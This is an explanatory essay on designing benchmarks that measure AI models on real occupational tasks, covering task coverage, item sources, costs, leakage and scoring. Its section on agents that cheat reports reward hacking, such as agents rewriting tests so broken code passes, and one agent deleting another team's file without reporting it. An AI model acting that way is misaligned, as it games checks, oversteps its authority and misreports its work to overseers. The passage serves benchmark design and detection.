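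In *BizCompass*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) match tasks even more loosely. Their benchmark tests business reasoning in analysis, trading and consulting roles. To check that it reflects real work, they collected the O\*NET tasks of 126 occupations and had a language model decide, yes or no, whether each task was related to any of a few topics assigned to its role. By this measure, the topics cover 88.2% of analysis tasks, 91.1% of consulting tasks and 70.5% of trading tasks.

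Almost anything a financial analyst does has some connection with risk, and the topic "risk management" alone matches 76% of the 1,068 analysis tasks. Each analysis task matches three of the six topics on average, which suggests that the model applied "related" very broadly.

More importantly, Hao and colleagues matched tasks to the benchmark's topics rather than to its test items. They would have got the same 88.2% if the benchmark had contained one question per topic instead of several thousand in total. The figure shows that the topics are relevant to business jobs, but it does not measure test coverage as the formula defines it, so it is not comparable to Mercor's 5%.

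A stricter rule counts an item as covering a task only if failing the item would be evidence that the model cannot do the task. If a model drafts an unusable will, that is evidence that it cannot draft legal documents. A wrong answer to an MMLU question on contract law is only weak evidence of this, and a wrong answer to a geometry question is no evidence about whether the model can care for people.

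People also need to check a language model's matches. Wang and colleagues had two annotators review 90 examples and report agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for activities. An error rate of about one in ten is tolerable for broad totals, but if one matched item is enough to count a task as covered (k = 1), a single wrong match makes an untested task look covered. Requiring five items makes this less likely, although a model that misclassifies one item may well misclassify four similar ones in the same way.

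### Whole tasks and steps

Builders can also divide a single task into steps. To estimate time savings, Wan and colleagues had a language model play a computer programmer and break down one O\*NET task about writing and revising programs. The model listed eight steps, including a conversation with the product manager, a review of existing code, a workflow diagram and a walkthrough with colleagues. A builder could test each step separately.

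High scores on steps can coexist with a much lower score on the whole task. Suppose drafting a will takes ten steps, from recording the client's wishes to checking the rules on witnesses, and every step has to be right. If a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes the whole will correctly with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. The general formula is pⁿ, where p is the success rate on each step and n is the number of steps.

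| Success on each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To complete 95% of ten-step wills, the model would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Real errors are seldom independent. If they all fall in the same few difficult wills, the model could complete as many as 95% of wills correctly. If each error falls in a different will, only 50% are correct. From the step scores alone, we can therefore conclude only that the model completes between 50% and 95% of wills correctly.

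Testing steps separately may also miss how a model's early mistakes spread or get corrected. Such tests usually supply the correct input for each step, whereas a model working through a whole task has to build on its own earlier output. An early mistake about who owns the house can make every later clause wrong. But a model that rereads its draft may catch the mistake, which it can't do when each step is a separate test.

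Wang and colleagues took records of agents working on existing benchmarks, divided each into a hierarchy of steps, and counted the smallest steps to measure complexity. Success rates fell sharply as the number of steps grew, even in software engineering, where agents did best. Patwardhan and colleagues likewise found lower win rates on longer GDPval items. The agents in both studies are now well behind the best current ones, so the results are better evidence for this general pattern than for any particular limit on what agents can do.

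Sun and colleagues include only whole workflows in *Agents' Last Exam*. They reject the task of applying a colour filter in a video-editing program because it is a single edit, but accept moving a running cheetah into footage of another race, which requires the agent to track the animal, cut it out, place it in the new scene and match the colours. An agent that can do each of these steps separately could still produce an unconvincing video.

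The coverage formula does not distinguish a step from a whole task. Five items that each require one clause of a will can satisfy k = 5 for drafting legal documents, just as five items that each require a complete will can. Builders who want to make claims about whole tasks should count only items that require the finished product.

### When to divide coarsely or finely

Coarse division suits broad comparisons between models, especially when items are scarce. Wan and colleagues found that their benchmarks for individual activities generally ranked models in roughly the same order as the average across all 143. A buyer who only wants to know which of ten models is strongest may therefore lose little by combining categories. But the ranking does not show whether the strongest model is good enough at any particular activity.

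Fine division is better when someone has to decide which work to give to a model. A task is worth splitting when a model is likely to do well on one part and badly on another, when mistakes in one part do much more harm, or when different people do the parts. Separating wills from patent applications meets all three conditions. Separating leases for flats from leases for houses probably does not, and it would double the number of items needed for little gain.

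A law firm that plans to have a model draft entire wills needs a pass rate for entire wills. A firm whose lawyers will check and combine the pieces can use results for single steps, provided it counts the checking time. Step results also show developers where a failed draft first went wrong.

Builders can support both fine and coarse scoring by labelling each item with the narrowest task it tests and marking whether it covers one step or the whole task. Readers can then combine the scores for drafting wills, leases and patents into one drafting score, which they could not split back into separate scores if only the average were published.

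## Writing and checking test items for each task

After choosing the tasks, builders need test items for each one. For a lawyer's drafting task, they could ask lawyers to write items, search chatbot conversations for requests about wills and leases, have a language model invent clients, or collect documents from past projects. Items cost from about ten cents to several hundred dollars each, and each source has its own typical fault.

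### Items written by professionals

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in the occupation and accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each recruit had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. They drew on real work products and supplied the request and the finished deliverable. Every item then went through several checks.

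1. An OpenAI model flagged possible faults, such as missing files or a request that looked like five minutes' work. Authors could overrule it.
2. A generalist reviewer confirmed that the item met the project's requirements.
3. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether the item was representative, and whether a colleague could complete it with the context supplied.
4. A third reviewer worked through revisions with the author until the item was good enough.

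Each item received at least three human reviews, with an average of five. About two-thirds of items include at least one reference file, such as a spreadsheet, drawing or recording.

Experts also rated how representative each item was of work in the occupation. The full set averaged 4.43 out of 5, although at least one item scored only 1. The average is encouraging, but most reviewers came from the same pool as the item writers. Reviewers also rated each item separately, so high ratings don't show that a set covers the occupation's range of work. For example, five contract-drafting items could each deserve a 5 even if the set contained no wills.

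The typical fault of professionally written items is that they are tidier than real work, because the author already knows the answer and can put everything needed to reach it into the request. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that workers often have to put effort into finding out what the task is.

### Items taken from user conversations

Real requests avoid that problem because the people who typed them were not writing a test. For ECONEVALS, Wan and colleagues drew on 4.5 million public conversations, most of them from free chatbot services whose users had agreed to publication. Comparing every conversation with every detailed work activity would have required 9.4 billion comparisons, so they narrowed the search in stages.

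1. They computed an embedding for each conversation and each O\*NET task. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts on similar subjects have similar lists.
2. They retrieved the ten most similar conversations for each task and had language models check the matches. This trial run picked out the 200 activities with the most good matches.
3. For those 200 activities, they retrieved the 300 most similar conversations for each associated task.
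4. Language models classified these matches in six rounds. The cheapest model made the first cuts, and a more expensive one re-examined what was left. The models saw only the user's messages, because the chatbot's long replies made them less accurate.
5. A model removed homework, jokes and requests that nobody could answer from the text alone. It then chose the user message most relevant to the activity as the test item.

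Wan and colleagues report a precision of 0.91 for the 143 activities that reached 50 items, meaning that 91% of the matches they kept were correct. At that rate, four or five items in a 50-item benchmark would belong to some other activity. They checked only 50 matches by hand, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 96%.

They also report a recall of 0.18, which is the share of activities covered (143 of the 806 that an exhaustive search might have reached), not the usual share of relevant conversations found. They separately checked 50 matches that the classifiers had rejected and disagreed with about a quarter of the rejections. Favouring precision was still sensible, because a wrong match distorts a score, while a missed conversation only leaves the builders with fewer items.

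This source typically over-represents whatever people happened to ask a free chatbot, and it can miss even common uses. The two most frequent activities in Anthropic's records of Claude use are modifying software to improve its performance and tutoring students who need extra help, and neither is among the 143. Chat messages also don't come with a professional's finished work to compare the model's output with.

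### Items written by language models

Language models can write items for tasks that nobody has yet brought to a chatbot. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, MIT researchers gave GPT-5 an occupation and one of its O\*NET tasks and asked for a realistic scenario of at most 150 words. The scenario had to describe a single situation, suit an experienced worker and not read like an exam question. GPT-5 also checked whether a model could answer each of the six scenarios for a task in text from the information supplied, and whether the scenario represented a meaningful part of the O\*NET task. The instructions for the second check give the example of a home health aide who helps clients wash, eat and dress, and note that writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers at most 10% of that task.

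When a scenario failed, GPT-5 wrote another, for up to ten rounds. As a final check, workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation had to confirm that the scenario was understandable, realistic and representative before rating any model's answers. If a worker said no, the survey replaced the scenario with another of the task's six, and no task ran out of scenarios.

That is some evidence that GPT-5 can write plausible scenarios, but each scenario needed only one worker's approval. The workers had also signed up to complete a survey, and may have approved mediocre scenarios so they could get on with it. GPT-5 was also one of the 41 models tested, and it might do better on scenarios it wrote itself, which a check for realism would not detect. Builders could have models from two developers write half the items each, then compare the results.

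For ECONEVALS, Wan and colleagues first tried asking a model for test queries, but it mostly rephrased the task description. They got better results from a simulated interview. A model invents a worker with a job title, an employer and some years of experience, and GPT-5-mini plays that worker. An interviewer asks the worker to share a chatbot prompt that saved 90–100% of the time the task usually takes. The procedure starts with the largest saving because saving that much time requires giving the chatbot nearly the whole task.

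A more capable model, GPT-5.2, then checks whether someone in the occupation would do this work and whether a chatbot could answer the prompt. If either check fails, the interviewer asks for prompts that saved progressively less time until GPT-5.2 accepts one. If none passes, the procedure starts again.

Backing off in this way yields items for almost every task, but each step back produces items that cover less of the task. For the lawyer's task of negotiating settlements, the verifier might reject every prompt that asks the model to handle the whole negotiation and accept one that asks for a list of talking points. The suite would appear to test negotiation when it tests only one step of it. Builders who use this method should publish the time saving at which the verifier accepted each item, so that readers can tell which items cover a whole task and which cover only part of one.

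When model-written items are flawed, they typically look plausible but don't resemble the work. The MIT survey had workers who could catch this, while ECONEVALS relied on another language model, which may make the same mistakes about a job as the model that wrote the items.

### Items built from past projects and public records

Past projects come with proof that a person could do the work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 per project. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the finished work. The final set contained 240 projects after review, including a few dozen from other sources. The original work had taken a median of 11.5 hours and cost an average of $633 per project.

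Test items collected from freelancers typically suffer from selection bias. Freelancers could sell only work that they had permission to share, which would exclude most wills drafted for clients. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, as in search-engine optimization. Of Upwork's 64 categories, 43 were eligible and 23 appear in the final set. They used Upwork's categories because O\*NET suited freelance work less well. A builder who wants a score for each O\*NET task would have to match the projects to tasks afterwards, and many tasks would have no projects.

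Test items can use public records when real work files are confidential. For JobBench, Li and colleagues had annotators sketch a scenario for a duty that workers want to hand over, and AI tools helped expand it into instructions, files and scoring criteria. Many of the files are real, including federal statistics, court filings and city ordinances. The easier half of the benchmark uses only real files, while in the harder half 51.7% come from public records and the rest are synthetic.

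Li and colleagues put each candidate item through three checks, and 71% passed. First, an AI agent looked for contradictions between the instructions, the files and the scoring criteria. Annotators then edited the item and could reject it. Finally, several AI agents attempted the item repeatedly, and it passed only if at least one attempt met more than 90% of its scoring criteria.

The last check catches criteria that are impossible to meet, but it also removes sound items that no current agent can complete, which makes agents look better than they would on an unfiltered set. Having a professional complete the item would also show that it is possible, without this bias. Projects with a finished human deliverable already have this evidence.

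### What the items cost

Wan and colleagues estimate that their model-written items for 43 occupations cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval's items cost at least $500,000. The table shows the cost per item, calculated from their estimates and the Upwork payments.

| Source of items | Suite | Cost per item | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | GDPval | About $429 | Writing and editing the item |
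| User conversations | ECONEVALS | About 11 cents | The researchers' own time |
| Language models | ECONEVALS | Less than 47 cents | Any review by practitioners |
| Past projects | Remote Labor Index | $41 | Recruitment, review and rejected projects |

OpenAI has not published what it paid, so the GDPval figure comes from a rough calculation:

cost = items × reviews per item × hours per review × hourly wage

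Reviewing 1,320 items five times each, at 109 minutes per review, takes about 12,000 hours. At the average wages of the 44 occupations, that time costs $566,296.

Wan and colleagues rate their confidence in this estimate as low to medium. It uses the 109 minutes that experts took to grade a model's output, because GDPval's paper does not report how long it took to review a new item. They consider the total a likely lower bound, since it leaves out the time spent writing. However, reviewing a request may be much quicker than grading a long deliverable. If each review took 30 minutes, the total for reviews would fall to about $156,000, and the synthetic items would still be more than 100 times cheaper.

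Wan and colleagues themselves regard GDPval's data as the better of the two sets, because its items require finished work products and make more use of tools and files. A builder with a limited budget can combine the two approaches, as the MIT survey did, by having a model write the items and paying practitioners to check them. For a legal suite with ten items for each of 22 tasks and lawyers charging $100 an hour, five 109-minute reviews of every item would cost about $200,000, while one 15-minute check of each model-written item would cost $5,500.

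### What a rank correlation of 0.67 shows

Cheap items are useful only if they give similar results to better ones. Wan and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same things. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

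where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

For each of 20 work activities, Wan and colleagues ranked ten models once on real user queries and once on synthetic ones. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.67. Two rankings would have that correlation if, for example, the models ranked first and sixth on real queries traded places on the synthetic ones, as did the second and third, and the fourth and fifth. Synthetic items can therefore separate strong models from weak ones fairly well and still put the wrong model first.

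A rank correlation also does not measure the level of performance. If three models pass 90%, 80% and 70% of the synthetic items but only 40%, 30% and 20% of the real ones, the correlation is still 1. A law firm that relied on the synthetic pass rates would overestimate each model's pass rate on real items by 50 percentage points.

The correlation of 0.67 could overstate or understate how well the two kinds of item agree. The same LLM judge scored both sets, so any bias it has toward a particular style would push both rankings in the same direction and raise the correlation. But each benchmark has only 50 items, and the resulting noise tends to lower it.

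Wan and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.67 between their synthetic scores and GDPval's scores for the same occupations. This is more impressive because professionals wrote GDPval's items and the two suites use different scoring methods. Part of the agreement probably reflects general ability, since a strong model tends to do well on most tests. Wan and colleagues therefore checked whether general benchmarks predicted GDPval's scores equally well. The synthetic items did at least as well in most comparisons, though not all the results were statistically significant. The items seem to carry some information about particular occupations, but they cannot replace items written by professionals for judging whether a model's work is good enough.

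A third correlation, of 0.86, is between synthetic results for activities that appear often in real conversations and synthetic results for activities that do not. Because both sets of results are synthetic, the agreement does not show that the items for rarely discussed activities resemble real work.

### How much context to supply

Item writers have to decide how much context to give the model. A competent professional would also fail an item with too little context, while a prompt with too much supplies part of the solution. Experts judged 89% of GDPval's items to be about as clear and detailed as instructions at work, 8% to be underspecified and between 2% and 3% to be overspecified.

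Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context by cutting GDPval's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter prompts omitted details about where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

The experiment shows that part of a model's score can depend on guidance in the prompt, but not which guidance mattered most, because the researchers removed several kinds at once. The difference matters because guessing the wrong format is a much smaller failing than using the wrong data. They also collected new work only from GPT-5, so it is unclear how much worse professionals would have done with the same short prompts. Newer models may cope better, which builders can easily check by running a full and a short version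 of the same item.

A reasonable rule is that an item should include the facts only the client or employer would know and leave out what a competent practitioner should know. For example, an item about a will should state that the client has remarried and has two children from the first marriage. It should not add that the new spouse may have a legal claim on the estate, since spotting this is part of the lawyer's job.

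Reference files can also make an item harder. Li and colleagues supply an average of 3.9 files per item, and some contradict each other, so the agent has to work out which source to trust, as a reporter or an analyst would.

### What self-contained text items leave out

The MIT survey supplied the most context, because its items had to fit entirely into a short text. One scenario tests the O\*NET task of assigning duties and scheduling shifts. Its prompt asks the model to manage a 150-room hotel for a weekend and specifies a limit of 760 working hours, two housekeepers off sick, a late linen delivery, a wedding and a broken lift.

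A real hotel manager would have to collect these facts from phone calls, a booking system and conversations with staff, which may be the larger part of the job. Some of the facts would change during the weekend, and somebody would object to the schedule. A good answer to the scenario shows only that a model can produce a sensible schedule once a person has gathered and written down the constraints.

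*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* acknowledges that its items leave out work with files and software, as well as repeated exchanges with other people. The survey also limited answers to 700 words to reduce the burden on the workers who rated them. That is enough for a shift schedule but not for a full commercial lease, so an item about leases would have to ask for something shorter.

Files are easier to add to a test item than other people are. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun and colleagues go beyond files and give the agent a virtual computer with the software a professional would use. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the MIT survey leave out work that depends on live conversation. A builder could have a second model play a client who reveals facts only when asked, but this client might be more patient and consistent than a real one, and its answers would vary from run to run.

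Builders who use only self-contained items should describe the tested task as, for example, "drafts a will from a complete written brief" rather than "drafts wills", because the evidence supports only the narrower claim.

### Leaked items and rotation

An item leaks when it or its answer enters a model's training data, or when an agent can find the answer online during the test. Leaks can greatly inflate a task score. Suppose a model could pass only half of a task's ten items without memorized answers, but six items have leaked and it has memorized good answers to them. It passes those six and about two of the other four. This raises its pass rate from 50% to 80%, which is enough to pass the task in a suite with an 80% threshold.

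The risk that a model has already seen a test item depends on the item's source. Conversations in public datasets may already be in a model's training data, along with the original chatbot's replies. GDPval's 220 public items have been online since 2025, so newer models may have seen them. Past projects are safer if nobody has published them. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and report that none of the project descriptions can be found by searching. Some of the finished work is partly visible online, so they supply a list of websites for agents to avoid.

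Sun and colleagues have released 150 of the 1,490 items in *Agents' Last Exam*, or about 10%, and keep the rest private. Of the full set, 323 items still await final quality control. The team plans to periodically replace older public items with private ones, so that developers always have examples to practise on but no public item counts for long enough to make memorizing it worthwhile.

A private pool can also help detect leaks. Sun and colleagues found that the public items are representative of the whole pool, so if a later model does much better on the public items than on the private ones, leakage is a likely explanation.

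When builders rotate items, the new set may be harder than the last, so a newer model could score lower than an older one without being worse. Builders can allow for this by rerunning older models on the new items or by keeping some items the same between rounds. Private items are also harder for outsiders to check for errors. They do not stay completely private when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives the items. Builders therefore need an agreement that the developer will not keep the items or train on them.

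Another defence is to replace the whole set of items for each new generation of models. A builder can do this if a new set costs less than $1,000 to produce, provided that practitioners check the new items too.

### A checklist for accepting an item

Builders can apply the same checks to test items from any source. They decide separately how many accepted items a task needs and how to score the outputs.

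1. **Task:** The item names the task it tests and says whether it covers the whole task or one step. A model that fails it would give readers some reason to doubt that it can do the task.
2. **Realism:** A practitioner who did not write the item confirms that it resembles real work and is a typical case.
3. **Solvability:** A practitioner has completed the item, or at least confirms that a colleague could, using only the instructions and files supplied.
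4. **Context:** The item includes the facts that a worker would receive, without hints about method that a competent worker would not need.
5. **Files and permissions:** Every file opens in the software available to the model. The owner has agreed to its use, and the builders have removed private details.
6. **Deliverable:** The request makes clear what the model should hand over.
7. **Origin:** The builders record who or what wrote the item, when, and from which source. If a model wrote it, they also record which one, and check whether related models do unusually well on it.
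8. **Difficulty:** The builders do not reject a sound item merely because current models fail it.
9. **Leakage:** A web search does not turn up the answer. The builders have decided whether the item will be public or private and when to replace it.
10. **Balance:** The item adds something to the set. If nine of a task's ten items already concern contracts, the tenth should probably be a will.

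## Deciding what counts as success

To define success, suite builders can judge each output against an absolute standard, compare it with a professional's work, score it against a rubric, check it with a program, or ask whether the person who ordered the work would accept it.

| Criterion | Question about one output | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute standard | Could the client or employer use it without edits? | Routine work with a recognized minimum, such as a standard lease |
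| Comparison with a professional | Is it better than, as good as or worse than a professional's version? | Work that can always be better, such as a legal brief |
| Rubric | How many of the listed points does it earn? | Long deliverables with many required parts, such as a tax return |
| Automatic check | Does a program find the result correct? | Code, calculations and data with a definite answer |
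| Acceptance | Would the client or maintainer take it? | Commissioned work, and changes to a product that somebody has to look after |

### Usable without edits

The MIT survey uses a nine-point scale. A rating of 1 to 3 means the output needs substantial or complete rework, 4 to 6 means it is useful after edits, and 7 or more means it is usable as it stands. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* reports a pass rate for each of the top three ratings, across all 41 models.

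| Rating | Meaning | Outputs with exactly this rating | Pass rate if this is the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | 10.3% | 60.0% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 22.7% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27.0% | 27.0% |

(The third column comes from subtracting one pass rate from the next.)

The same outputs therefore pass 60%, 49.7% or 27% of the time. One could truthfully report that models succeed at most of these tasks or that they fail at nearly three-quarters of them. The third column also shows that few outputs only just passed, and that almost half of those rated 7 or more received a 9.

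The minimum rating for a passing answer matters even more when a model must reach a certain pass rate to pass the task. Suppose a lawyer rates a model's ten legal drafts 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 5 and 3. The pass rate is 80% if the minimum is 7, 50% if it is 8 and 30% if it is 9. If the suite requires an 80% pass rate, the model passes the task only with the minimum of 7.

The gap between success rates at the lowest and highest bars should shrink as models improve. The MIT researchers project that if progress continues at its recent pace, which they regard as a fast scenario, frontier models will succeed on 88–97% of tasks at the lowest bar and 78–91% at the highest by 2030.

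Only the rating of 7 is an absolute standard, since 8 and 9 require the rater to compare the output with what an average worker would produce. All three depend on how a hypothetical manager would view the output, and managers differ in what they accept. The survey also collected ratings only for model outputs, so it can't show how often human work would have scored 7 or more. A pass rate of 60% might be respectable compared with office workers' first drafts.

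### Wins, ties and losses

Comparison with a professional supplies the missing human baseline. In each of GDPval's blind comparisons, the model wins, ties or loses.

Counting ties differently can change a model's win rate considerably. Suppose the wills a model drafts win 30 of 100 comparisons, tie 20 and lose 50. The win rate is 30% if ties count as losses, 40% if each counts as half a win, and 50% if each counts as a full win. GDPval's 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 counts ties as full wins.

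A loss means only that the expert preferred the other version. To find out how bad the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the same occupation to rate GPT-5 outputs that had lost.

| Second expert's rating | Share of GPT-5's losses |
|---|---|
| The model's version was actually better | 23% |
| Acceptable but subpar | About 48% |
| Bad, and not fit for use | About 26% |
| Catastrophic | About 3% |

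(The paper gives a combined 29% for bad and catastrophic. The 48% is what remains.)

The 23% mostly reflects disagreement between raters. With the acceptable outputs included, around 70% of the losing deliverables were good enough to use.

These percentages are shares of GPT-5's losses, not of all its outputs. GPT-5's win rate in the paper was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of the losing outputs were unfit for use, those made up at most 18% of all its outputs. If the outputs that won or tied were all usable, GPT-5 would have passed a test of basic usability about 82% of the time, more than twice its win rate. GPT-5 is now well behind the frontier, but newer models' win rates could understate their usability in the same way.

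Presentation explains some of the difference. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to check its deliverables, including how each page looked, removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

Winning does not guarantee that an output is usable either, because the professional's version may also be poor. The same model will get a higher win rate if weaker lawyers write the wills used for comparison. But comparison has no upper limit, because builders can replace the human version with a stronger one once a model wins nearly every time.

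### Severe errors

A pass rate gives every failure the same weight. A badly formatted will and a will that a court would throw out each count as one failure, although the second may do hundreds of times as much damage.

A model with a higher pass rate can be a much worse choice if its failures cost more. Suppose an ordinary failure costs a law firm $300 to correct, and an invalid will costs the client's family $200,000. One model fails on 20 of 100 drafts, all in ordinary ways, at a total cost of $6,000. Another fails on only 10, but one of them is an invalid will that nobody notices, so its failures cost $202,700.

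Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the savings from using models leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. By the rough calculation above, 3% of losses is at most 2% of all GPT-5's outputs. That rate may be acceptable for slide decks but not for prescriptions.

Small tests can easily miss rare, severe errors. If a model makes a severe error in 2% of its drafts, a ten-item test will contain none about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Builders should count severe errors across the whole suite and write extra items for situations where such errors are likely. They also need to define a severe error before they see any outputs. For a legal suite, the definition could cover making a document invalid, revealing a client's secrets and citing a case that does not exist.

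*SQBench* (Sun, 2026), a benchmark of office, research and software work, scores completion and risk separately. (*Agents' Last Exam* is by a different Sun.) To pass, an output must meet every functional requirement and trigger none of ten kinds of risk, which include invented facts and actions beyond the agent's authority. Of 2,348 outputs that met every functional requirement, 113 (4.8%) failed because of a risk. Not all of these failures were severe, since breaking a format rule blocks a pass just as deception does. Builders who adopt this approach should report each kind of error separately.

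### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good output should contain and gives points for each item. It suits long deliverables because a rater can check one item at a time, and developers can see what went wrong from the items that lost points.

With a rubric, points for minor items can hide a failure on a major one. The client in the earlier example, for instance, has remarried and has two children from the first marriage.

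| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the client and revokes earlier wills | 15 | 15 |
| Deals with every asset on the client's list | 30 | 30 |
| Names executors and a guardian | 20 | 20 |
| Uses clear and consistent wording | 20 | 20 |
| Warns that the new spouse may have a claim on the estate | 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **85** |

The spouse's claim could take much of what the client meant to leave to the children, so a competent lawyer would not send out the draft without a warning, despite its high mark of 85%.

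Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, includes a similar case. A client moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify. It did not tell her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027 and could lose the tax break if the sale was delayed. OpenAI's Astra missed this cutoff in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus identified it in all five.

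Anna asked only about the two dates, and the agent answered correctly. It would have earned full marks under a rubric that covered only her question. The case therefore depends on a tax expert thinking of the deadline when writing the criteria.

Raising the pass mark does not reliably solve the problem. Surge AI requires an attempt to satisfy at least 95% of a task's criteria. On a rubric with 20 criteria, an output could miss the deadline and still pass by satisfying the other 19, while another could fail for missing two trivial criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, but its failed attempts may still have included useful work.

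A better remedy is to mark some criteria as blocking, so that an output that misses any of them fails regardless of how it scores on the rest. The warning about the spouse should be blocking, but the clear wording probably should not. Builders should use the label sparingly, since a rubric in which every criterion is blocking gives no credit for partly successful work.

Even a careful rubric covers only what its author foresaw. A model asked to draft a will could earn full marks and still invent a clause that leaves the house to the wrong person. Raters therefore need a general instruction to fail any output with a severe error, even if the rubric doesn't mention it.

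### Automatic checks

A program can score thousands of outputs cheaply and always gives the same output the same score. Automatic checks suit work with a definite answer, such as a calculation or a piece of code, but they can reject correct work and accept bad work.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, is an example of the first fault. A model receives a description of a bug and must change the code to fix it. The model succeeds if the changed code passes all the project's unit tests, small programs that check how the code behaves. Three software developers reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release.

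OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and these flaws fall into three groups.

- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5%):** These require details that a correct solution does not need. One test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
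- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%):** These check for things the description did not ask for. In one case, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three.
- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

OpenAI chose to audit only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. That is still well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

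Flaws like these matter most when models are strong. If the 82 problems were all impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Narrow tests also favour a model that has memorized the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included a parameter memorized from the software's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the problem description did not clearly specify it.

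Builders can catch many of these faults by having a practitioner read a sample of failed outputs and mark any that are correct. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun and colleagues have experts confirm that each item's scoring limits are neither impossibly narrow nor too loose. The expert time these checks require reduces the savings from automatic scoring.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work. This is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as meeting a task's checks while going against its purpose. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might rewrite the tests so that the broken version passes.

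The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

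If two agents both pass 80% of a suite's automatic checks, but one cheated on a quarter of its passes, that agent passed only 60% without cheating. Builders have to look for cheating in their own suite and can't just subtract Gray Swan's rates from their results, because how often an agent cheats depends on the task and the opportunities it offers.

What builders tell agents may also affect whether they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Builders should therefore run agents separately, with no access to earlier submissions, and hide the scoring tests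 from them.

When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access, deletes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human fix, and tells the model not to modify the tests.

Reading the record of each run will catch some of the remaining cases. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the detected rate of cheating as a minimum because the model may miss some. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks and has a program detect when an agent uses them. This is more reliable for the planted loopholes, but it does not measure how often agents find others. Whichever method they use, builders should count a run with cheating as a failure and publish the cheating rate separately.

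### Acceptance by a client or maintainer

Honest work that passes every test may still be rejected. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and were written by agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would have rejected roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents could not revise their work after receiving comments, as a human developer could, so the result does not show that they were incapable of acceptable work.

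Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) around a maintainer's decision about whether to accept code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover whether the code works, follows the project's conventions, and fits its existing design. An output that misses a blocking criterion scores zero, and any other output receives a weighted score.

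Some criteria test thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a competent developer would infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. Anna's tax deadline is the same kind of requirement.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, the best result when the benchmark launched in October 2026, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3, the weakest of the eight models Cognition compared, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new version has 43% more blocking criteria, but its tasks are also much larger, so the added criteria explain only part of the drop in scores.

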